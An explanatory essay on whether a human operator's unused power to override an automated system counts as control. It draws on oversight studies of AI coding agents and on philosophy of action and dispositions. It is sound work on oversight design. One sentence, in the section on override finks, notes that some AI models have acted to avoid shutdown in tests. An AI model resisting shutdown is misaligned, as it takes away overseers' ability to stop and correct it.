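# Unused overrides and real human control: does the power to intervene count when it is never exercised?

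## What is the difference between having control and using it?

Human oversight means putting a person, the operator, in charge of a machine that works largely by itself. The operator can, at least in principle, stop or correct the machine. Operators include the driver of a car that steers itself on the motorway, the pilot with the autopilot engaged, the technician in a refinery control room, and the caseworker whose software decides benefit claims. They also include the programmer who sets an AI agent to work. An agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as editing files or running commands. When the automation is good, an operator may go months or years without intervening, and it is then unclear whether the operator is in control of anything.

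Suppose two benefit offices use the same software to decide claims for housing support. In each office, one operator, Mara in the first and Jonas in the second, watches the decisions on a screen and can hold any of them before the payment or refusal goes out. Over a year, the software decides identical claims in both offices and makes no serious mistakes, and neither operator holds anything. But Mara would have stopped a bad decision. If the software had refused a family because it had matched them to a stranger's income record, she would have seen that the figures did not fit and held the refusal. Jonas would have let it go out. Their logs are identical, so an auditor who had only the logs could not tell which operator would have intervened.

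Any difference between Mara and Jonas lies in what each would have done in a case that never came up. This is hard to observe, but important safeguards depend on it. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, will require makers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The article requires that people have this ability but does not specify how often they must use it. In hazardous industries, a safety case, the documented argument that a plant or vehicle is safe enough to run, may count a person's response to an alarm among the layers of protection. AI developers reason in a similar way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, concludes that effective oversight does not require a person to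 approve every action, only "being in a position to intervene when it matters". If the person in that position is like Jonas, each of these safeguards lacks something it was assumed to have.

### Overrides and two kinds of control

An override is an act by which a person stops, reverses or replaces what an automated system is doing or has decided. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, also counts disregarding an output. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervention" more narrowly, for a temporary change after which the automation takes over again. His example is a car that parks itself. The driver may pause it while children walk past, or briefly take the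 wheel to keep the car off the soil around a tree. Both acts are overrides. Rewriting the parking program so that it avoids trees in future is a reconfiguration, though it may well determine more of what the car does.

People can override a machine for reasons other than its mistakes. Anthropic sorted half a million interruptions of its coding agent, Claude Code, by apparent reason. In 32% of cases, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 7%, they had got enough help and wanted to carry on alone.

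Exercised control is control that someone uses by actually intervening or making decisions. Dispositional control is the ability and readiness to intervene if needed, whether or not the need arises. The word "dispositional" comes from philosophy, where a disposition is a property such as fragility, which a glass has even if nobody ever drops it. Mara has dispositional control over the claims software, and Jonas appears not to. Whether hers is control in the full sense depends on one's theory of control.

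An operator whose job is to decide each case can exercise control without ever overriding the system. For example, a doctor who studies five hundred scans, compares each with the software's reading and agrees every time has exercised control five hundred times.

### In, on and out of the loop

How much an empty log can show therefore depends on the person's role in the process. *In the loop, out of sync*, a study of how people assign blame for the errors of AI systems, sets out the usual division. With a human in the loop, an automated decision takes effect only once a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and the person steps in only when necessary. With humans out of the loop, people in effect give up control once they have deployed the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person over the loop, who sets objectives and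 reviews aggregate performance but is no more involved in any single decision than someone out of the loop. Mara and Jonas are both on the loop, so a year without interventions leaves no record of their judgment. An operator in the loop would have left a year of approvals, though these might not reflect much judgment either.

People also move between these positions. At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. New users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of continuous work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. The figures are consistent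 with that interpretation, but also with experienced users setting harder tasks, which people interrupt more often. Neither figure measures whether users stepped in at the right moments.

Outsiders seem to care little whether an operator approves decisions or stands by to intervene. *In the loop, out of sync* reports an experiment in which 260 participants read about an AI triage tool that misclassified a patient, who then died. They rated the nurse operating the tool about equally responsible whether the nurse had to authorise its decisions or only had to step in when necessary. Ratings differed greatly only when the nurse was out of the loop altogether. An operator on standby can thus expect a full share of the blame, whether or not the job gave them a real chance to prevent the harm.

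### Why a year may pass without an override

At least five explanations fit a log with no overrides in it:

- The system made no errors that called for one.
- The system, or the people who built it, had adapted to what the operator would accept.
- The operator missed the errors.
- The operator saw the errors and deferred to the machine.
- The override did not work, so that even an operator who tried it changed nothing.

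Designers want systems to run without errors. Herrmann holds that intervention should be the exception, and that a system whose users must routinely step in should be replaced or reconfigured. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly should stay out of production until its makers have dealt with the risks. By that standard, an empty intervention log is a good sign about the system, and it would be odd to hold it against the operator. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Either fewer errors or staff growing used to trusting the tool could produce such a fall, and the two averages aren't enough to separate these explanations.

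An operator may also have nothing to override because the system has adapted to them, which looks the same from outside. If the developers of the claims software know that Mara holds every refusal based on a single data match, they may stop the software from issuing such refusals, and she will never have to press the button. An agent can also stop to ask a question before anyone needs to interrupt it. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. In these cases the operator's power has had an effect without an override. But operators may accept decisions that are wrong, and software tuned to please Jonas would learn to produce decisions that look tidy, whether or not they are right.

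People often miss errors even when they know they are supposed to be checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The instructions warned that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality, and in two of the six tasks the agent's code contained a defect that those checks did not catch. Participants handed in the defective code in 43 of 71 attempts at these two tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

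The same experiment suggests that an activity log can be a poor measure of diligence. When participants caught the defect, they spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it, and took nearly twice as long. They were presumably using the extra time to read. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the defect). These were laboratory tasks with mostly intermediate programmers, so the miss rate may not carry over to a workplace, though the gap between confidence and performance seems more likely to.

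Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger test with a worse result. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Real users may be more careful, since the testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic published the result to announce a feature that replaces manual approval. Real users approve 97% of permission prompts, which alone proves little because most prompts probably concern safe commands. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do say no when a question seems worth their attention.

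In human-factors research, automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself, and complacency is the failure to monitor automation closely enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, uses the standard division of automation-bias errors into omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's bad advice. Complacency sets in when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. *The VIBE-HI framework*, which deals with AI-written software in health care, notes that both tendencies affect experts as well as novices and are hard to correct with simple training.

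An operator who defers has noticed a possible problem but lets the output stand. In the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the typical case is an operator who fears the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later turns out to be correct. Sometimes the pressure is explicit. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Its advisers had the formal power to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they doubt that they could explain themselves well. The paper calls overrides that do not work "pseudo-options". Its examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that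 ignores the operator's input by default.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI to write and test software, states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". The rule is reasonable where the operator must check every case and those cases have included enough machine errors. It does not apply to Mara, whose software made no serious mistake all year. Nor would a long list of overrides have cleared Jonas. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not in itself a sign of good oversight, and Sterz and colleagues mention people who overrule accurate outputs out of distrust, or to feel needed in a badly designed job.

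### What a capacity to intervene consists of

The explanations that reflect badly on the arrangement each point to something missing. Put positively, an operator who has not yet intervened is able and ready to do so only if five things are in place:

- A working mechanism: a control that really does stop, reverse or replace what the system is doing.
- Detection: the operator would notice the problem.
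- Skill and time: the operator would know what to do about it and could do it before the harm was done.
- Authority: the organisation allows the operator to override and acts on the result.
- Willingness: the operator would choose to do it.

All five conditions must hold at once, so the whole is more likely to fail than any one of them. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold together about six times in ten.

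This list is close to the one in Sterz and colleagues, who require causal power over the system, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Authority is a separate item here because an institution can grant or withdraw it without changing the machine or the person. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* of the AI Act also lists authority separately, requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A formal right may still be of little use. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, defines override authority as the right to refuse, modify or replace an output, and notes that oversight also depends on whether the institution will accept the consequences of an override. To make the right usable,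 the EDPS checklist recommends that the job description state that the operator may override, and that the operator be able to halt the entire system on suspicion of a wider fault without risking reprisal.

Detection and skill are hard to separate in practice. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the six beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that knowing how to program helped people find faults more than familiarity with the tool did.

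These conditions help identify what is wrong with Jonas. He may have been unable to recognise the stranger's income record, or able to recognise it but under orders from his manager to keep the queue moving, or able to notice and free to act but not bothered. For Sterz and colleagues, the first three of their conditions suffice for moral responsibility, but effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. On that account, Jonas is useless as a safeguard both if he could not be bothered and if he had no means of knowing, but he is fully responsible for the refusal in the first case and not to blame in the second. The hardest case to place is the one in which he could have known but had stopped looking because for months there had been nothing to see. Sterz and colleagues leave open whether such learned carelessness is a lapse of self-control or a sign that the person's intentions no longer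 fit the job.

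## Can someone who never intervenes be in control?

Mara held no decision all year, so if she controlled the claims software, she did it without intervening. Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) describes the best-known philosophical case of such control, a driver coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car. The driver is content with its speed and direction and may never adjust either. Frankfurt argued that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* (2011) takes the case to show that guidance requires the ability to intervene but no actual intervention.

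Frankfurt wanted to explain what separates an action from something that merely happens to a person. On the dominant theory, which goes back to Donald Davidson, a movement is an action if the person's own beliefs and desires caused it in the right way. Frankfurt focused instead on what happens during the movement. He called behaviour purposive when a mechanism is in place to correct it if something disturbs its course, and he counted purposive behaviour as action when the person guides it. The widening of a person's pupils in dim light is purposive, but it isn't an action because the person doesn't guide it.

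The claims software is like the pupil in this respect. It may repeat a failed search or recalculate a sum, but that doesn't put it under Mara's guidance. Only her being ready and in a position to intervene could do that. Even then, whether she is in control is a separate question from whether the software's decisions are her actions, and both are separate from whether she is to blame when one goes wrong. Frankfurt used the driver as an example of action, but the driver is a more convincing example of control.

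### Ready, and in a position

Three of the five conditions for a capacity to intervene put an operator in a position to step in: a working mechanism, skill and time, and authority. Willingness makes the operator ready to step in. Detection is partly a matter of both, since an operator is not in a position to intervene if the screen hides the income figures, and is not ready if they have stopped looking at those figures.

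The philosopher Alfred Mele challenged each half of Frankfurt's condition with a different version of the coasting driver. *The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter, 2023), a paper written for one of Mele's courses, describes both. In the first, the driver is not in a position to intervene because a mind-reading demon would paralyse him if he ever decided to. In the second, a reckless driver could brake but is not prepared to, because he has resolved to coast no matter what. Both men coast because they want to, so Mele concludes that they are performing an action and that Frankfurt's condition is unnecessary.

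That may be right about action, but it doesn't show that the first driver is in control. If a child ran into the road, he would hit the child however much he wanted to stop. An operator whose button doesn't work is in the same position, even if he feels in charge for years.

The reckless driver is a harder case. Carter defends Frankfurt by reading "prepared" weakly, to mean only that the driver is able to intervene. In Carter's own variant, a reckless man heading for a cliff has resolved never to brake, but he brakes when he sees his family standing across the road. On the weak reading, though, Jonas was also prepared all year, because his hands and his hold button worked. No benefit office could rely on preparedness in that sense. The variant is more useful for showing that a strong enough reason can move someone who had no plan to intervene under any circumstances. An office needs to know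 which reasons, if any, would move Jonas.

Mara also does not need a separate intention about every payment. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) replies to Mele that the coasting driver may intend only to get home, letting the car coast because this does not get in the way. A standing aim that claims be decided correctly would likewise be enough for Mara, provided that a wrong decision would prompt her to act.

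### The man who stands by

Nine years before the coasting driver, Frankfurt (1969) described another character who never has to act, in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. He was arguing against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him decide and act as Black wishes. Otherwise, Black will do nothing. Jones then performs the action for his own reasons. He had no alternative, but Frankfurt finds him exactly as responsible as if Black had been absent, because Black's presence made no difference to what happened.

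The debate since has mostly been about Jones, but a standby operator is in Black's place, with power over the outcome and no part in producing it. Frankfurt gave Black advantages that few operators have. Black is "an excellent judge of such things", Jones's face may always twitch when he is about to choose one way and never when he is about to choose the other, and Black may use whatever means are strong enough. With a signal that reliable and an override that certain, a supervisor who never intervenes plainly has control over the result. The example shows that such control is possible, but not whether any actual operator has anything close to it.

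Black's power also differs in kind from Mara's, because he can ensure a particular outcome. Mara can hold back a refusal, but doing so doesn't give her the right income record. She controls whether certain errors leave the office, which is less than controlling what the office decides.

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, distinguishes two kinds of control that a driver usually has together. A driver who turns his car to the right has guidance control insofar as he actually guides it that way, and regulative control insofar as he has the power to guide it another way, such as left. Jones has guidance control but not regulative control.

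In a driving lesson in a car with dual controls, two people can each have a different kind of control. Suppose the learner turns right, as the instructor wants, but the instructor would have used the second set of controls to force a right turn had the learner tried to go left. The learner guides the car but could not have taken it anywhere else, while the instructor could have taken it elsewhere but has not guided it. Mara is in the same position as the instructor.

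Frankfurt's "guidance" can be confused with Fischer's "guidance control". Frankfurt's term covers a driver who does nothing, whereas Fischer's requires someone to be actually guiding. The software was under Mara's guidance in Frankfurt's sense if she was ready and able to step in, but she had no guidance control over its decisions in Fischer's sense. She did have guidance control over her own conduct in letting those decisions stand. Fischer ties responsibility for an omission to guidance control of the omission itself.

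### Reasons-responsiveness

Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out two requirements for guidance control in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) summarise the theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, then adapt it to machines through their tracking and tracing conditions.

First, the process that leads to the person's decision must be moderately reasons-responsive. It must allow the person to recognise strong reasons to do otherwise, and to act on them, across a broad enough range of circumstances. Philosophers call the capacity to recognise reasons receptivity and the capacity to act on them reactivity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street but cannot bring himself to do it. He is receptive but not reactive, as is an operator who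 spots the stranger's income record and freezes.

Second, the process must be the person's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random method and is still responsible for the result.

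This theory suits the idle operator because it asks what a person would have done in other situations in order to learn about the process at work in the actual one. Suppose Mara let the year's decisions stand because she read them and found nothing wrong, while Jonas cleared his screen by reflex. Then they differed all year in how they handled the decisions, and a wrong refusal would only have revealed that difference.

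A serious difficulty is how to describe the process at work. Jonas can read an income record perfectly well. The process responds to reasons if it was "Jonas assessing a claim", but not if it was "Jonas clearing the queue on a slow afternoon". The narrow description seems better, because the broad one would put almost any competent person in control, whatever they did at the desk. The narrow description also helps with the operator who stopped looking because there had been nothing to see for months. His habit does not respond to reasons, so he has lost control of the cases he lets through. But if he knew what the job was for when he let the habit form, he is in much the same position as the man with the coin, and he has to answer for letting it form.

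### Are the machine's decisions the operator's actions?

If being ready and able to intervene were enough to count as acting, every payment Mara allowed would be something she did. Di Nucci comes close to this conclusion while arguing that Frankfurt's two examples contradict each other.

In this argument, the action is killing Smith. Jones has no alternative only if he kills Smith whether or not Black steps in. But if Black steps in by manipulating Jones's brain and nerves, Jones can no longer correct or stop his own movements, so they are not under his guidance. On Frankfurt's account of action, Black then kills Smith, using Jones as a policeman uses a baton. Jones, who was about to decide against killing Smith, has avoided killing anyone. So he had an alternative, and the counterexample fails.

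One reply is that Black might intervene only briefly, like a passenger who grabs the wheel to make the exit and then lets Jones drive on. Di Nucci answers that Jones, left to himself, would turn back, so Black would have to keep hold of him or keep watch. This answer is weaker than it looks, because Frankfurt allows Black to use not only direct manipulation of the brain but also a threat, or a potion or hypnosis that produces an irresistible urge. Frankfurt defined purposive behaviour by corrections that help it reach its end, and a man with an irresistible urge to shoot still raises the gun and corrects his aim. Di Nucci assumes that the man must also be able to call off the shooting, but Frankfurt's definition doesn't require this. The contradiction therefore holds when Jones is a puppet but is doubtful when he is under a compulsion. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle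 of Alternate Possibilities'* (2009), objects more radically that nothing could cause a person to perform an action he cannot avoid, because the idea conflicts with what acting is. If so, Frankfurt's counterexample fails in all its versions.

A footnote of Di Nucci's matters more for oversight. It suggests that, on the guidance view, Black takes part even when he does nothing, because he keeps the capacity to intervene. Di Nucci's later paper has a starker case, in which Ian shoots Jen and an invisible superhero who could have redirected the bullet sees no need to. Di Nucci allows that Ian and the superhero may both have guidance of the shot, and so may both kill Jen intentionally.

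In an office, this view counts far too many people as agents. Mara would have decided every claim, and so would a supervisor with a master switch and a technician watching the server, if they were equally ready. It is more natural to say that the superhero let Jen die and that Mara let the payments go out. The coasting driver seems different because he is already driving home, and coasting is part of that. Being ready and in a position to intervene can give a person control over a process without making its results that person's actions.

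Letting something happen can still be a person's own conduct, perhaps even when they never decided to let it happen. Di Nucci draws on Carolina Sartorio's argument about a bystander who watches a child drown. She holds that he stays on the shore because he never formed the intention to jump in, not because he formed an intention not to. If she is right, Jonas can let a bad refusal through without deciding to, just by never forming the intention to stop it.

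### Blame when the override would have failed

Suppose a wrong refusal does reach Jonas's screen and he lets it go, not knowing that his hold button has been dead for months. Fischer (1986), in *Responsibility and Failure*, discusses a case of the same form. A man walking along a beach sees a child struggling in the water, believes he could easily save the child, and decides not to bother. The child drowns. Unknown to the man, sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer judges that the man is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child, which he could not have done. He says the same of a man who sees a mugging from his window and doesn't call the police, when his telephone line is dead.

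By this reasoning, Jonas is responsible for not trying to hold the refusal, but not for the refusal reaching the family. Fischer distinguishes what people are responsible for from how much blame they deserve, and only the first depends on whether the telephone line works. The man at the window deserves the same blame whether or not his call would have gone through. Likewise, the dead button doesn't reduce the blame Jonas deserves. An operator like Mara, who would have pressed it at once and found that nothing happened, would have had no control over that refusal and would deserve no blame for it.

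Some obstacles do not seem to excuse a failure to act. Fischer's 1997 paper discusses two of Alison McIntyre's cases, in which a forest ranger is too lazy to start a backfire to stop a forest fire. In the first, his fuel tank is empty and his matches are wet, so he could not have stopped the fire and is not responsible for failing to. In the second, his equipment works, but a neurologist is monitoring his thoughts and would have changed his mind if he had seriously considered acting. This time he seems responsible for the fire's advance, because only his own decision kept him from acting. Randolph Clarke reaches a similar verdict on a man who forgets his promise to babysit, when a scientist would have stopped him from remembering it. Clarke holds the man responsible for not turning up because he is responsible for forgetting. Such cases led Fischer to give up his earlier view that responsibility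 for an omission always requires the ability to do the thing omitted.

An operator's override can fail in both ways. A dead button is like the empty tank. A manager who would have talked Jonas out of any hold he seriously considered is the closest office equivalent of the neurologist, though people can resist managers. If Jonas missed the refusal because he had stopped looking, he is like the forgetful babysitter, and whether he is responsible for the refusal depends on whether he is responsible for having stopped looking.

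The line between these obstacles is hard to defend. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* sets out a step-by-step argument against it. If sharks in open water mean that the man is not responsible for failing to save the child, then so do penned sharks that someone would have released had he gone in. The same is then true of an obstacle that would have arisen in his own mind. An override button that works when tested is like the penned sharks if managers would reverse any hold the next morning. Philosophers disagree about whether Jonas would then be responsible for the refusal or only for not trying to stop it. The answer matters to an office deciding what to charge him with, but less to one deciding whether it had a safeguard, since the family would have received the refusal either way.

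## When does a capacity to override count as real?

A benefit office has to decide what counts as having a safeguard before it can find out whether it has one. The obvious proposal is that Mara can stop the claims software if and only if she would stop it if it went wrong. Philosophers long treated all unused capacities this way. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if it underwent the stimulus. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break if struck. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), calls the analysis "Simple indeed – but false" and credits the refutation to C.B. Martin.

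Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, attached to an electrical wire. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In one version, the wire is dead, but the device makes it live the instant anything touches it, so it would conduct if touched even though it isn't live now. On its "reverse cycle", the device is attached to a live wire and makes it dead at a touch, so the wire wouldn't conduct even though it is live now. A disposition is finkish if it would vanish as soon as the conditions that trigger it occurred. A thing has a finkish lack if it lacks a disposition but would gain it under those conditions.

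One objection is that no real device acts instantly, so a little current would always get through. Lewis replies that many responses take time to complete. If the response is enough current to electrocute someone, then an ordinary fast circuit breaker is a fink, because it cuts the current off before that much has flowed.

Lewis repaired the analysis by tying a disposition to the property of the thing that would help cause the response. A fragile glass has some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to make it break. A property is intrinsic if it belongs to the thing itself and not to its surroundings. On Lewis's analysis, x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause x to give r. B must also be the whole of x's own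 contribution. Otherwise a glass with only half of the properties needed for fragility would count as fragile if the blow would give it the other half. The live wire on the reverse cycle counts as live because it has its B until something touches it, while the dead wire counts as dead because it has no B yet.

For Lewis, a thing's dispositions depend on its intrinsic properties. He describes a sorcerer who watches over a glass, resolved to make it unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it. The glass is intrinsically the same as the others from its production line, so Lewis holds that it is just as fragile, and that the protective disposition is the sorcerer's. His other example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother. Lewis says the disposition that protects Willie is the brother's.

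The repair doesn't help with a mask, which leaves the basis of a disposition in place but blocks the response. A glass packed in styrofoam keeps its molecular structure but wouldn't break if struck. An antidote masks a poison in the same way. Lewis answers by describing the stimulus more carefully. A poison, he says, kills when a person swallows it without its antidote. Similarly, one could say that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes a tension between this answer and Lewis's treatment of the sorcerer. If packing can take away a glass's disposition to break when struck, that disposition isn't intrinsic after all. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen accept that consequence and keep the simple analysis.

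A mimic makes an object respond as if it had a disposition it lacks. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and the Hater of Styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it isn't fragile in the ordinary sense.

### Four untested overrides

Each of these complications has a counterpart in Mara's office. In all four cases, the software has run for a year without a serious fault, so nobody has had to find out what would happen if one occurred.

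As an example of a fink, suppose Mara's hold button sends its command through the same server that supplies the income records. If the server fails, the software starts refusing families on incomplete records, and the button stops working at the same moment. On an ordinary day, Mara can hold any refusal she likes, so she has control over ordinary errors. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield argues that a disposition survives a fink only if the fink is external. On this view, a glass that a sorcerer has enchanted in advance to turn itself rubbery when struck is not fragile. Lewis disagrees and allows built-in finks too. If Handfield is right, Mara's power over server failures depends on whether the server counts as part of the override. The button alone may have a power to stop the software that would vanish when the server failed, but an override that includes the server never had the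 power to stop it during a server failure.

So the supplier can truthfully say that the button works, but the office cannot truthfully tell families that Mara protects them from this fault. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, proposes asking what would happen if the basis and the stimulus were independent except in jointly producing the response. Engineers could apply the same condition by designing a stop so that whatever makes it necessary cannot also disable it. This is harder to guarantee when the fink is the system that the operator is supposed to stop, and some AI models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests.

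A flood of alarms is a mask, something that interferes with a disposition without removing it. Suppose the button has its own line, but a server failure sets off four thousand warnings, most of them trivial, with the important one on page eighty. Mara still has a working button and the knowledge and will to use it, but she probably wouldn't find the warning in time. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, argues that a mask need only make a response less likely, and that it can be present even if nothing ever triggers the disposition. Bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility whether or not anyone drops the glass. By the same reasoning, the alarm settings weakened Mara's control over server failures all year, though not her competence. This difference matters most to the manager who has to fix the problem. As Turyn points out, anyone predicting what will happen next time needs to know whether a thing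 has lost its disposition or something has merely interfered with it. Here the manager might achieve a lot by cutting the number of warnings, while retraining Mara would achieve little.

Now suppose that the button has never worked, but the software has its own check, which halts all decisions when refusals suddenly rise. Any fault that would make Mara press the button would also trip the check. She would press the button, the refusals would stop, and she would believe that she had stopped them. This is a mimic, because Mara appears to control the software but has no control before the emergency or during it. Families still have whatever protection the check provides. The people writing the safety case need to know this, because if they count Mara and the check as two layers of protection, they will have counted the check twice. An engineer might even remove the check, thinking that Mara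 makes it redundant.

Lewis's analysis handles this mimic correctly, because Mara's pressing the button would not be a cause of the halt. The styrofoam dish is harder, because the sound it makes helps cause its destruction. Mara's case would be more like the dish's if pressing the dead button left a log entry and a technician who read it then shut the software down. It is less clear that she would lack control in that case. Lewis observes that some dispositions don't require a direct process. HIV, for example, is a lethal virus even though it kills by letting other infections in. Control seems to resemble lethality here. An operator who can stop a system only by phoning someone who will unplug it can still stop it, as long as that person answers.

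Finally, suppose that nobody watches the screen, but a backup team in another town normally has no access to the claims software. An emergency alarm would summon the team and unlock its accounts within two minutes, and the team would halt the software before any letters went out. Like the dead wire with the electro-fink, the team has a finkish lack, because it has no control until the alarm goes off but would then stop the software. The office as a whole does have control, because it includes the alarm and the locked accounts. That isn't enough for a family whose claim is wrongly refused, because a single refusal would not set off the alarm, and so nobody could stop it.

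### Able in general and able now

Philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket has the general ability to serve. At the service line, with ball and racket, she also has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from serving. When the four thousand warnings arrive, Mara keeps her general ability to stop bad refusals but loses the specific one, or most of it. This is why it sounds wrong to say that she loses her ability to stop them, and also wrong to say that she can stop them.

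Kadri Vihvelin draws a slightly different distinction, which Clarke explains in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*. A narrow ability includes the skill and the physical and psychological capacity to use it at the time. A wide ability also requires favorable surroundings. A native English speaker with laryngitis still has the skill but lacks the narrow ability to speak. The same is true of an operator who has fallen asleep at four in the morning, while Mara in the flood has the narrow ability but lacks the wide one. A training certificate is evidence of skill, but not of narrow or wide ability.

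The conditional analysis also applies to abilities: a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. A well-known counterexample, discussed in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017), is Betty, who is in a coma. She can't raise her arm, but she would raise it if she tried, because she could try only if she were no longer in the coma. Jonas has a milder form of the same problem. He would hold the stranger's refusal if he tried, but he has stopped reading the screen, so nothing would prompt him to try. Unlike Betty, he could start reading again. Still, an inspector who asked Jonas and Mara to press the hold button would find no difference between them.

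Michael Fara and Vihvelin, two of the "new dispositionalists", try to do better by treating abilities as dispositions. For Fara, a person has the ability to do something in certain circumstances if and only if they are disposed to do it when they try in those circumstances. Because a mask leaves a disposition in place, this explains why Mara seems to keep her ability in the flood. To deal with Betty, Fara claims that nothing can be disposed to respond to a condition it cannot be in. He says that a rubber ball nailed to a wall, for example, is not disposed to bounce when dropped. Randolph Clarke objects that a ball's bounciness should not depend on whether it is nailed to something. Vihvelin deals with Betty by suggesting that an ability may be a bundle of dispositions, including those involved in choosing for reasons. Vetter and Jaster reply that a coma might leave all of these mechanisms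 intact and merely deprive them of input. To have an ability, at least in one important sense, a person must be able to set the mechanisms going.

Clarke's broader objection is that people who ask what was up to someone don't care about general capacities. If something would prevent a person from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to them, then, as he wrote in a 2009 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity". A new dispositionalist can reply that the theory was only ever about general ability. Clarke's condition is still useful for judging what was up to an operator. Catching the important warning was not up to Mara if head office chose the alarm settings and she could not filter the warnings, but it was partly up to her if she had a filter and never switched it on.

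Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, makes a similar point with an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns. Obstacles can also last so long that they become normal. Fara holds that a barrel nailed to a restaurant floor has lost its disposition to roll, because being nailed down is now its normal condition. Whittle would rather say that the barrel itself is still disposed to roll, as other barrels are, but the barrel together with its nails is not. On either view, if every serious fault in the claims software brings a flood of warnings, the office can't keep treating the flood as a chance obstacle to a power Mara still has. *Abilities to do otherwise* argues that the definition of any ability should include a set of circumstances. By that standard, the claim that "the operator can override the system" is incomplete unless it specifies the circumstances.

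An ability also requires less reliability than a disposition. In Vetter and Jaster's example, Usain Bolt has the ability to match his best time over 100 metres, although he almost always fails when he tries. He isn't disposed to do it, because a disposition requires a fair rate of success. Similarly, an operator who catches one wrong refusal in twenty has shown that she is able to catch them, but an office shouldn't rely on her to do so.

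### Does safety need the disposition or only the conditional?

To a family, only the truth of the conditional seems to matter, because they want the wrong refusals to stop. In the offices with the automatic check and the backup team, the refusals would stop even though Mara has no power over them. Where the server failure disables the button, the refusals would go out, and it wouldn't comfort the family to learn that the button itself was sound. Likewise, someone deciding whether to provoke Willie should take his brother into account, regardless of whose disposition it is.

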